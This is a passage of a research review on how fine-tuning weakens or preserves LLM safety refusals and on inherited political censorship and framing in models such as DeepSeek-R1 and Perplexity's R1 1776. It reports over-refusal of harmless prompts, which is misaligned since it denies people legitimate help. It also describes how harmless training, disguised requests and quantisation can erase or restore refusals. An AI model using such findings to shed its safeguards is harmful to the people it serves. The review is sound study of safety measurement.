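Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training choices cause much of the damage that earlier studies reported. They first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with the settings that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had used. The model then answered 16.0% of 520 harmful requests, where any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as an answer. Next they varied the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the number of examples per update. The best combination reduced the share of harmful requests answered to 4.6% and raised the model's instruction-following score from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. When they trained on Alpaca instead, the share fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the instruction-following score also fell, from 4.98 to 4.67.

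The better settings made the training updates smaller or smoother. Kim and colleagues found that models tended to comply with more harmful requests the further fine-tuning moved their weights from the original values. They also added random noise to the original model's weights, without any training. As the noise grew, the refusals disappeared while the model's general usefulness was still declining slowly. It therefore seems to take a smaller change in the weights to remove refusals than to damage other abilities, whatever the corpus contains.

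The number of passes over the training data has no consistent effect on harmful compliance. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, harmful compliance stayed high at a high learning rate however long they trained, but with a lower rate and longer training it fell from 15.6% to 8.6%. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) at the National Research Council of Canada found that it rose or stayed level over five passes. A later study from the same institute, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), found that it usually rose in the first pass or two and then fell, but could not explain the fall. An owner can't assume that stopping early is safer, and should test the version that will go into use.

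LoRA usually helps preserve refusals, but not always. In Kim and colleagues' Dolly experiment, it reduced harmful compliance from 16.0% to 3.7%. In *Skin-Deep* (2026), however, nearly all of the seven starting models answered every harmful test request after a small amount of harmless LoRA training. One had already answered 84% before training, but five that had answered 4% or less also lost almost all their refusals. Knowing that a model was trained with LoRA is therefore little help in judging how far it has moved.

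### How much the starting model matters

Kim and colleagues also trained two newer models on Dolly. Their comparison includes a second set of harmful requests, written to get around refusals, and a set of harmless requests that resemble them. The averaged weights in the table come from a method described below.

| Starting model and training | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered well |
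|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary settings | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, best settings | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, averaged weights | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary settings | 63.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, best settings | 13.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, averaged weights | 3.1% | 70.6% | 87.6% |
| Phi-3 3B, ordinary settings | 49.0% | 80.0% | 82.9% |
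| Phi-3 3B, best settings | 18.3% | 65.7% | 77.6% |
| Phi-3 3B, averaged weights | 1.5% | 49.4% | 78.6% |

With the same data and ordinary settings, Qwen answered four times as many plain harmful requests as Llama. Better settings helped all three models, which supports the main argument, but Qwen and Phi still answered more than one in eight. The figures for disguised requests are much worse, but they are harder to interpret because the comparison omits the models' scores before fine-tuning, and some models may have already answered many of these requests.

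Kim and colleagues therefore answer the fragility studies only in part. Harsh training explains the most alarming figures, such as 75% after 100 examples, but not the 45% that Guo, Chen and colleagues measured after 5,000 examples with LoRA, when the model had lost only three points of general knowledge. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that some loss of safety is inevitable, and derives theoretical limits on how much capability a model can gain without it. Both positions can be right if careful training can make the loss small but not zero, as most of the measurements suggest.

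A model that refuses few harmful requests before fine-tuning has few refusals to lose. Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave four small assistants 1,840 harmful requests and had another model judge the replies. Qwen3 4B gave harmful replies to 27% of the requests before any fine-tuning and to 8.5% after LoRA training on school maths problems. On a hosted service, the provider's measures may also affect how many refusals remain. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca or Dolly, its harmfulness score fell. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the fine-tuning process, which they could not inspect.

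### The subject and format of the corpus

Two corpora of harmless instructions can have very different effects. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 15,000 examples from Orca, a Microsoft collection of detailed explanations written by GPT-4, using the same ordinary settings that had weakened refusals with Dolly. Harmful compliance was 0.0%, and 0.2% with 50,000 examples. The instruction score was at least as good as with Dolly or Alpaca.

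They note that Orca resembled a public safety dataset slightly more than the others did, but they doubt this explains the result because the similarity was only 0.013, on a scale where identical data would score 1. Hsiung and colleagues had found a small effect in the other direction, where similar data did more harm.

A better explanation may be that Orca's answers resemble what an assistant would have written. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones their Llama model had written, then trained the model on those. It lost far fewer refusals than it did with the original answers. The questions and training procedure were the same, so the extra loss came from the unfamiliar answers. The family's messages are also very unlike what an assistant would write, so training on them may remove many refusals.

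The subject of the training data seems to matter less than the form of the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on school maths, science problems with reasoning, multiple-choice science questions and yes-or-no reading questions. The share of harmful replies was 5.1% before training and between 3.6% and 7.8% afterwards, a narrow range for four quite different tasks.

For Qwen3 8B, three of the four results were close to the original 6.8%, but the multiple-choice questions raised the figure to 35.8%. Much of this increase was false because the model had learned to reply with a single letter. It often answered a harmful request with "C" or something similar, and the judge marked many of these replies unsafe. A firm that trains a model to sort tickets into categories could get a similarly alarming score even if the model can no longer explain anything, including anything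 dangerous.

### Adding refusals to the corpus

An owner can also include some refusals in the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 instructions from Alpaca. Each example paired a harmful request with a safe reply from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. Adding a few hundred of these examples, about 3% of the data, made LLaMA 7B much less likely to give harmful answers and barely changed its scores on three standard tests.

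When the number of safety examples was raised to 2,000, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The wording of the examples mattered too. Models trained to decline harmful questions ("How do I...?") were more likely to obey harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") than models trained to decline harmful instructions. A family would therefore do well to include refusals written as chat messages, since formal ones might not carry over to chat.

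Bianchi and colleagues started from pretrained models, so they showed how to teach refusals, not how to preserve those a developer had already trained in. Kim and colleagues tested preservation by mixing the same safety data into Dolly and Alpaca while training an already aligned Llama 2. On Dolly, harmful compliance was 4.8% with the safety data and 16.0% without it. On Alpaca, it was 9.8% with the data and 18.5% without it. Adding the data slightly lowered the instruction score.

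They also tried a stricter method called A-GEM, which constrains the direction of each update:

gradient on safety examples · gradient on corpus ≥ 0

The dot product is negative when a step that helps the model learn the corpus would raise its loss on the safety examples. A-GEM removes the conflicting part of such a step. On Dolly, it reduced harmful compliance to 0.6%, but the instruction score fell from 4.46 to 3.81, and the share of good answers to harmless requests fell from 80.5% to 67.6%.

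Newer models show the same trade-off. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that safety examples raised the rate of successful defence above 90% for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, but both models then refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic.

### Methods that need no safety examples

An owner may have no suitable refusals to add, or may not want to write any. Kim and colleagues propose averaging the model's weights during training instead:

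average = η × previous average + (1 − η) × current weights

The average starts at the original weights, and η sets how slowly it moves away. On Dolly, the averaged model answered 2.7% of harmful requests and had an instruction score of 4.33, compared with 4.46 for ordinary training. With a larger η, the model answered no harmful requests, but its instruction score fell to 3.29 because it had learned less from the data.

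The formula doesn't fully explain why the method works. The best result used η = 0.25, so the original weights' share of the average would be a quarter after one step, a sixteenth after two and less than a millionth after ten. That is too little to hold a model near its starting point through thousands of steps. Kim and colleagues got better evidence from a simpler experiment, in which they blended the finished model's weights with the original ones. Compliance with harmful requests fell as the original weights' share grew, while usefulness stayed fairly steady. A family could try this after training, though the model would probably also sound less like the aunt.

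In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) test a method that measures how strongly each example in a batch would change the model, then trains only on the 20% closest to the median. They fine-tuned three assistants with LoRA on four tasks in turn (general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension) and averaged harmful compliance over the four stages.

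| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random fifth | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| The selected fifth | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| All examples, O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |

The random fifth is a control for the effect of training on less data, which accounts for about a fifth of the improvement for Qwen2.5 and nearly half for the other two models. O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for successive tasks from overlapping, did nearly as well on Qwen3. A penalty for moving away from the aligned model's predictions hardly helped. Results varied widely across stages and runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for Llama's selected fifth.

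Selection requires 51% more computation. It did not lower average performance on the tasks by more than a fraction of a point, but those tasks repeat the same skills in thousands of examples. A private corpus may mention a fact only once, and selection could easily skip that example because it skips four-fifths of them. Selection might also protect the family less, because it compares examples with the rest of the corpus, and even a typical family message is far from anything an assistant would write.

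SafeLoRA corrects the adapter after training. It uses the difference between the aligned and pretrained models' weights to estimate which directions in weight space account for the alignment, then projects any adapter updates that depart too far from those directions back onto them. The owner needs both versions of the model but no extra data.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA's effects varied with the model and training data. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on maths, one version cut harmful replies from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. For the same model trained on science problems, the safest version cut harmful replies only from 3.6% to 3.3%, while accuracy fell from 74.1% to 67.7%. For Qwen3 8B trained on the same science problems, SafeLoRA increased harmful replies and lowered accuracy.

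Refusals can also be restored after fine-tuning, as the recovery with ten safety examples showed. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes another method, which raises the model's loss on harmful answers while trying to preserve what it learned from the corpus. According to the paper, this is possible because fine-tuning shifts refusals to less influential parts of the model without erasing them.

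### Losing only the over-refusals

Both the family and the firm want to lose the over-refusals and keep the other refusals, but training that preserves refusals tends to preserve or increase over-refusals too. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the best settings for Llama reduced harmful compliance by 11 points and good answers to harmless requests by 6. LoRA reduced good answers by 7. Some of the lost answers may have been poor rather than refused. The averaged weights kept both figures close to the best, so the link isn't absolute.

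The link is much clearer when training adds refusals. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to decline requests for political manipulation. The model's rate of unsafe replies on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, although the training data concerned only politics. But its refusal rate also rose from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, which the safety tests alone would not have shown.

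One cause of over-refusal, according to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), is that a model learns to associate refusals with harmless parts of harmful requests as well as with the harm. If many of the harmful requests in training begin with "write a step-by-step guide", the model may associate refusals with that phrase and then decline a request for a step-by-step guide to descaling a kettle.

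Research on model internals suggests that refusals of harmful requests and over-refusals are at least partly separable. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) found that harmful requests and wrongly refused ones look different in some middle layers but become entangled in deeper ones. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a single direction governs refusals of harmful requests across tasks, whereas over-refusals follow directions that vary with the task. Weakening the single direction therefore disrupts the refusals an owner wants to keep without properly fixing the over-refusals. This is a reason to doubt that a corpus of blunt answers will remove only the over-refusals.

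Training on contrasting examples has worked better. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of requests on the same political subject, one asking for manipulation and the other for something legitimate. They added about 5,000 of the legitimate requests to the training data and penalized departures from the original model's answers. On new pairs, the model refused 4.2% of legitimate requests, down from 32.9%, and still refused 87.7% of manipulative ones, down from 91.9%. The firm could do something similar with pairs such as a question about which products react dangerously and a request for help using them to hurt someone.

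Over-refusal also depends on who writes the harmless answers. In a related comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside dataset with the model's own, after checking that they weren't refusals. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, but unsafe replies increased slightly. Changing the wording of the training refusals can also reduce over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each one into the statement that declines and the reason for declining. Models trained only on the reasons made fewer false refusals and rarely became less safe.

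López-Ávila and colleagues studied one subject and mainly one model, which had hardly any over-refusals until they trained it to refuse more. They showed how to add a narrow set of refusals without many unwanted ones. An owner who starts with an overcautious assistant has to remove unwanted refusals instead. The same pairs should help, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Comparing the model before and after

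An owner can learn what a particular run changed only by testing the starting and fine-tuned models on the same dangerous and harmless requests under the same conditions, and even then a single comparison can be misleading.

Fraser and colleagues measured how much refusals vary with the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on Dolly and on an equally large part of Alpaca, repeating each run five times with different seeds. They saved each model after every pass through the data and tested it on 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data with the same settings complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

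Even a single model, with no further training, scored differently on repeated runs of the same test. Asked to insult Asian students, a fine-tuned Llama scolded the user in one reply and produced xenophobic abuse in another. Scores varied more after fine-tuning than before. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased Llama's average harmful compliance but had no clear effect on Mistral's.

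The paper calls both starting models instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the pretrained versions, so the high compliance rates may be poor evidence of how a deployed assistant would behave. Results still varied between identical runs, which makes it risky to claim from a single run that one method preserves refusals better than another. A family that will use only one model can skip the extra training runs and ask that model each question several times.

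The choice of test can change whether fine-tuning appears to make a model safer or less safe. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on maths, it was safer than the starting model on one collection of harmful requests and less safe on another. The choice of judge also matters, since a judge that scores compliance counts more failures than one that scores harmful content. This is because a model can comply with a harmful request without producing anything harmful. Owners should read a sample of the replies themselves, especially if the model has learned to write very short ones.

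Comparing the models request by request also helps. Suppose the firm tests 200 harmful requests, and the starting model answers 8 while the fine-tuned model answers 16. If 12 requests went from declined to answered and 4 went the other way, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. If 8 went from declined to answered and none went back, that probability falls below 1%. The totals are the same in both cases, but the second is much better evidence of a real change. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) similarly proposes limiting how often safety gets worse during training, instead of limiting the average loss, because an average can hide a few serious failures.

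The family also needs to compare the model's answers as the aunt with its answers as an assistant. The model has learned to write like the aunt, who has never refused a request the way an assistant does. Even if it answers a dangerous question as the aunt in the family chat, it may still decline the same question as an assistant. The table gives invented results for such a model.

| Model and role | Dangerous requests answered | Frank harmless questions declined |
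|---|---|---|
| Starting model, as assistant | 4% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned model, as assistant | 5% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned model, as the aunt | 35% | 2% |

The model's refusals would be nearly intact in the assistant role but mostly gone in the aunt's voice, so testing only one of them would understate or overstate the harm from training. The family would also have to decide who may talk to the aunt. No published experiment has made this comparison with a model trained on family messages. The nearest support comes from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who recommend rewriting safety tests in the format the model learned, because that is how people will use it. The family would therefore put the dangerous requests into a chat thread, in the words a fourteen-year-old cousin would use.

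## What happens to inherited political framings and censorship

Most of the evidence on inherited framings comes from Chinese models. Chinese rules require AI services to respect the official line on subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, so researchers know which positions to look for. The gap between Chinese and other models is also wide enough to measure. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked both groups 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers, but the differences were smaller on less sensitive questions. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the Chinese models refused 30–60% of the questions and the Western models at most 3%.

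### Why a framing is harder to find than a refusal

A user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a slanted answer gives no such warning. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured refusals and slanted answers separately in nine open models that accept images, seven of them Chinese. They asked about sensitive subjects in Chinese and English, mostly by showing a picture, and collected 21,708 replies. Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it showed "state-aligned framing", meaning that it advanced the Chinese government's account against the documented record.

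One model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a military parade that conveyed national pride. Another called a detention facility a vocational training centre. About three-quarters of the slanted replies contained a substitution of this kind. A search for refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the slanted replies.

The same study compared four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

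| Model | Refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Counting only refusals would make Qwen appear to have become more open. The trend may have causes other than a change in censorship. The models differ in size and design, and the typical answer grew from 203 to 806 characters, which leaves more room for a slant. The newer models may also recognise more of the pictures, and a model has to recognise a famous protest before it can give the official account of it.

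Framing is also hard to judge. Three human experts labelled a sample of 200 replies, and their agreement was 0.97 for refusals but only 0.39 for framing, where 1 is perfect agreement. The main judge model detected fewer than half of the replies that most of the experts considered slanted, so the true rates are probably higher. Framing was 3.2 times as common in Chinese models as in the others according to the main judge model's labels, but only 1.6 times as common according to a second judge model's.

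Framings may also be harder to remove. Refusals on many subjects open in similar ways and share some internal directions, so training on casual replies can weaken them together. A framing consists of choices throughout the answer, such as whether to write "incident" or "massacre", and those choices vary by subject. A family chat that never mentions Tiananmen Square contains no target tokens that would correct the model's framing of it. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both a DeepSeek-R1 model and Qwen3. If many framings depend on one such feature, unrelated training could disturb them all, though none of these studies tested that.

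### Where framings come from

Some of a model's political leaning probably comes from its training data rather than from any decision by its developer. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the English training data of three open model families and used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral (anything without a clear political side).

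| Dataset and use | Documents with a political leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, pretraining for OLMo 3 | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3, midtraining for OLMo 3 | 4.9% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb, pretraining for Falcon 2 | 4.5% | 2.27 |
| The Pile, pretraining for Pythia | 6.2% | 2.55 |
| SFT data for OLMo 3 | 2.6% | 6.28 |
| Preference data for OLMo 3 | 2.3% | 4.46 |

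There was less political text in the assistant training data than in the pretraining data, but it was more one-sided. The labelling models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

Ceron and colleagues then measured stances on eight policy issues, including migration and social welfare. For each issue they scored a dataset as

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing documents)

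A dataset with 60 documents in favour of a policy and 40 against it scores +0.2. The models responded to 239 policy statements, each in many wordings, and their answers were scored on a similar scale. The models' stances closely matched those of their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.92 after pretraining and reached 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning.

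The researchers acknowledge that a correlation across eight issues doesn't prove that the data caused the models' stances. The pretraining datasets also had such similar political leanings (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model would probably match even a dataset it had never seen. The result is consistent with models absorbing the leanings of the English-language web, but it doesn't show which dataset a particular opinion came from.

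Political framing also varies with the language of the question. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, state-aligned framing appeared in 16.0% of replies to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of replies to English ones. In the two models from outside China, the rate rose from 1.6% in English to 6.4% in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Multi-part case study on China's media* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Developers outside China had no obvious reason to train their models to follow the Chinese government's line, so the most likely source is the Chinese text in the training data. A family that writes in two languages could therefore get different political framing in each, and fine-tuning on messages in one language might not change both equally.

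### How much supervised fine-tuning changes a model's values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked when models' stances changed during assistant training. They adapted 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the subject, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's value on a subject is the average probability of each stance across its answers. If its average for "neutral" rises from 0.30 to 0.68 during training, the drift is +0.38.

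One study trained two copies of each of four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, one on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the other on Alpaca's synthetic examples. On immigration, WildChat raised the share of neutral responses from a small Llama model by 0.38, nearly all of it within the first 9% of training. Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 0.15.

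Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. In WildChat, 72% of the examples that touched on the test subjects were neutral, probably because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. In Alpaca, 67% were supportive, which may reflect the agreeable tone common in synthetic data. A model can evidently pick up a political stance from the way its training answers are written.

Preference training on two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, changed the model's stances much less. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers differed in length or tone but took the same side, so training on them did little to favor one stance over another. Bhatia and colleagues call this a low value gap and conclude that preference training on such data causes "minimal to no value drift". However, some of their figures show larger shifts. With UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13,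 but support on climate change rose by 0.20 with one training method and 0.27 with another, both larger than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

The findings on pretraining and SFT are compatible. In OLMo 3, the pretrained model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant, though weakly and inconsistently. SFT may determine how readily the model expresses a stance whose direction came from pretraining.

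An owner who fine-tunes a model again uses the method that changed stances most in these experiments. The family seldom hedges in its messages, so training on them would probably make the model less neutral, at least on subjects the family argues about. The firm's tickets contain no politics, but their obliging tone could push the model towards agreement, as Alpaca did. It is uncertain how far either corpus would change a deployed assistant's stances, because Bhatia and colleagues started from pretrained models, which had no developer-trained stances to override.

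The model's political views may also shift on subjects the corpus doesn't cover. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* that training GPT-4.1 on one-sided economics answers also shifted its views on subjects such as criminal justice.

### Two kinds of censored answer in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers, is the best-studied case of political censorship in a model's weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 censored and other models did not. They drew 96 sensitive categories from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They kept the questions that R1 censored and that none of three non-Chinese models treated as unsafe.

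R1 skipped its usual reasoning in all of these cases. It refused to answer in 2.7% of them and gave a template answer favourable to China in the other 97.3%, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come.

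The researchers gave the same questions to R1 in translation and to other DeepSeek models.

| Model and language | Censored answers |
|---|---|
| R1, English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1, Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six models distilled from R1, English | 0.15–0.30% |

The selection makes V3 and the distilled models look less censored than they are, because nobody searched for questions that those models would censor. But selection alone doesn't explain R1's high rate. On 30 newly written questions for each of the 96 categories, R1 censored every answer in 66 categories and more than 90% of answers in 86.

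DeepSeek-V3 is the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. Template answers made up 12.9 of its 13.4 points, and most of its few refusals concerned Tiananmen Square. The distilled models are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples derived from R1. They learned much of R1's skill at mathematics and coding but almost none of its censorship, presumably because few of the examples dealt with politics. This suggests that a student model doesn't pick up its teacher's political line from text that doesn't express it.

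A few political examples can be enough to make a model censor a subject. Naseh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 1,000 reasoning problems and added 30 of R1's template answers about Taiwan. The resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and became more likely to censor other sensitive subjects. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the change. Ten examples with the same refusal had a slightly stronger effect than the 30 template answers.

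This is closer to an owner's situation than the experiments on pretrained models, because the training began with a finished assistant. If the chemicals firm's tickets include a few dozen copies of a lawyer's statement about a recalled product, the model might learn to recite that statement whenever a customer asks about that product, and perhaps about other products.

R1's censorship also depended on the task. The researchers found no censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate nearly 2,000 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. A firm that uses a Chinese model only to summarise documents may never see a template answer, even though the same weights would produce one in reply to a direct question.

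### What R1 reasons about but leaves out

Comparing R1's written reasoning with its answer can reveal facts that the answer omits. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used DeepSeek's own online service to ask R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects that Chinese authorities had censored. In 12 cases (1.9%), the service returned an error or a blank reply, which may have come from a filter outside the weights. In another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning mentioned the subject but the answer contained none of the subject's key words. Neither problem occurred with 20 subjects unrelated to China.

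These rates can't be compared directly with the much higher ones in *R1dacted*, because the two studies counted different things. Qiu and colleagues counted an answer as suppressed only if it dropped every key word, so an answer that named Taiwan and then recited the official position would not have counted.

They also looked for words that R1 tended to leave out. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given, and compared it with R1's actual answer. On specific events, R1's answers contained words such as "transparency", "oversight" and "media" less often than V3's did. On general social issues, R1's answers more often contained "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Communist Party's newspaper.

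This comparison is weaker evidence than the missing key words. V3 received the reasoning as a prompt with no further instruction, so it may have reviewed that reasoning. That would explain why "suggestion", "improve" and "objective" were also among the words missing from R1's answers. The difference in "transparency" is harder to explain this way, though a reviewer might use that word too.

R1's reasoning can also be slanted. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1 failed all ten tests on Taiwan's status in both Chinese and English, and its reasoning included a statement that it had to convey the One China principle accurately. Comparing the reasoning with the answer would not reveal such a slant, because both contain it.

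The way a provider runs the model seems to matter too. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1 with mostly Western models on 100 questions about China. R1's answers differed significantly from theirs, but the answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. That result is hard to reconcile with the near-total censorship reported in *R1dacted*. The provider's prompt format or settings may explain some of the difference, so results from one provider's copy may not hold for another's.

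### Retraining R1 to answer

In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer censored questions. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reported that the prompts came from users who had agreed to their use for training. Perplexity said finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts of the work, but did not disclose where it got them.

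The company then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and judge models assessed how often it evaded questions or gave overly sanitised answers, so the test covered some framing as well as refusals. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, describes the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and reports that it did as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning.

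Independent tests support the claim about censorship better than the claim about accuracy. Naseh and colleagues sent all 10,030 of their questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's service and found no refusals or template answers. For 600 of the questions, they compared R1 1776's answers with uncensored answers they had obtained from the original R1. GPT-4.1 judged the original's answer more accurate in 58% of cases, and OpenAI's o3 did so in 62.5%.

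In one example, R1 1776 said that the dissident Qin Yongmin had been a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a democratic manifesto. He was neither, though he signed the manifesto. Both errors exaggerate his part in the democracy movement. A single example can't establish a pattern, but it shows how a model trained to speak freely about a subject might replace one distortion with another. It also shows why unchanged mathematics scores are weak evidence of accuracy on the retrained subjects.

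The judges in this comparison had to choose the better of two answers, so the percentages don't show how many errors either model made. Naseh and colleagues found that the original R1's answers were closer to those of OpenAI's o3-mini than R1 1776's were in 70% of cases. They take this as a sign that R1 1776 may be more biased, but that depends on treating o3-mini as neutral.

None of these tests shows whether R1 1776's longer answers still omit or soften particular facts. Naseh and colleagues tested only in English and looked for template answers, the crudest kind of framing.

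### When the censorship came back

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. They used a program that searches for subjects a model avoids and then checks each one with several requests. At full precision, the model refused none of ten groups of subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. The same model stored in an 8-bit format refused all ten, in both English and Chinese.

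Quantisation saves memory by rounding each weight to one of a limited set of values, which can be stored in fewer bits. If those values are 0.01 apart and retraining moves a weight from 0.502 to 0.504, both versions round to 0.50 and the change disappears. A move from 0.504 to 0.506 becomes a jump from 0.50 to 0.51, five times the original change. Rounding can erase some of the changes made by retraining and exaggerate others. That may be how the refusals returned, but Rager and colleagues didn't test the cause.

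The problem affected Perplexity's users. One of its engineers confirmed to the researchers that the company had tested the full-precision model but was running the 8-bit version on its service. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship on the same service, perhaps because they tested it later or used the full-sized model, which could respond differently to rounding.

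Studies also disagree about how much the smaller model censors to begin with. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter distilled model refused subjects across the whole range of Chinese political topics, whereas Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of its answers. The two groups asked different questions and may have run the model differently. Either result alone would give a family or firm the wrong idea of how the model might behave in another setup.

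People who run models at home often use 8-bit or smaller versions because the full weights don't fit in memory. The family should therefore test the exact file it plans to use. A test before quantisation would have missed all ten groups of refusals in this case.

### Training a model towards a stated position

R1 1776 was trained to answer questions, not to take a particular side. Bhatia and colleagues also tried to move models towards a chosen stance. For each of 9,453 prompts on their 11 subjects, they had a Qwen model write one answer in favour and one against. They used the pairs for preference training, rewarding support in some runs and opposition in others.

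How far fine-tuning shifted a model's political stance depended on the method and on the stance it started with. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raised a small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred responses were supportive, which matched the model's existing tendency. When the preferred responses were opposed, the model moved only part of the way, and opposition never became its main stance. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises departures from the starting model, changed support by at most 0.02, though weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. A firm can therefore expect to find it harder to reverse an inherited position than to strengthen it.

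Ceron and colleagues cite other research in which political training made models slightly less left-leaning, and in which steering a model in one language also affected its answers in others. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) investigates how a stance on one topic spreads to others by fine-tuning four models on six political topics. It distinguishes neurons involved in politics generally from neurons specific to one topic. Changing the general neurons could shift the model's stance on topics the owner never meant to alter.

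A model may also adopt a position when asked about it directly but not apply it elsewhere. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* with ten broad human values, such as security and conformity, which are less specific than political positions but underlie many of them. They used LoRA to train three models on survey questions about how much a statement would motivate the model, on a scale from 1 to 6. They targeted one value at a time, setting all its answers to 1 and leaving the answers for the other nine unchanged.

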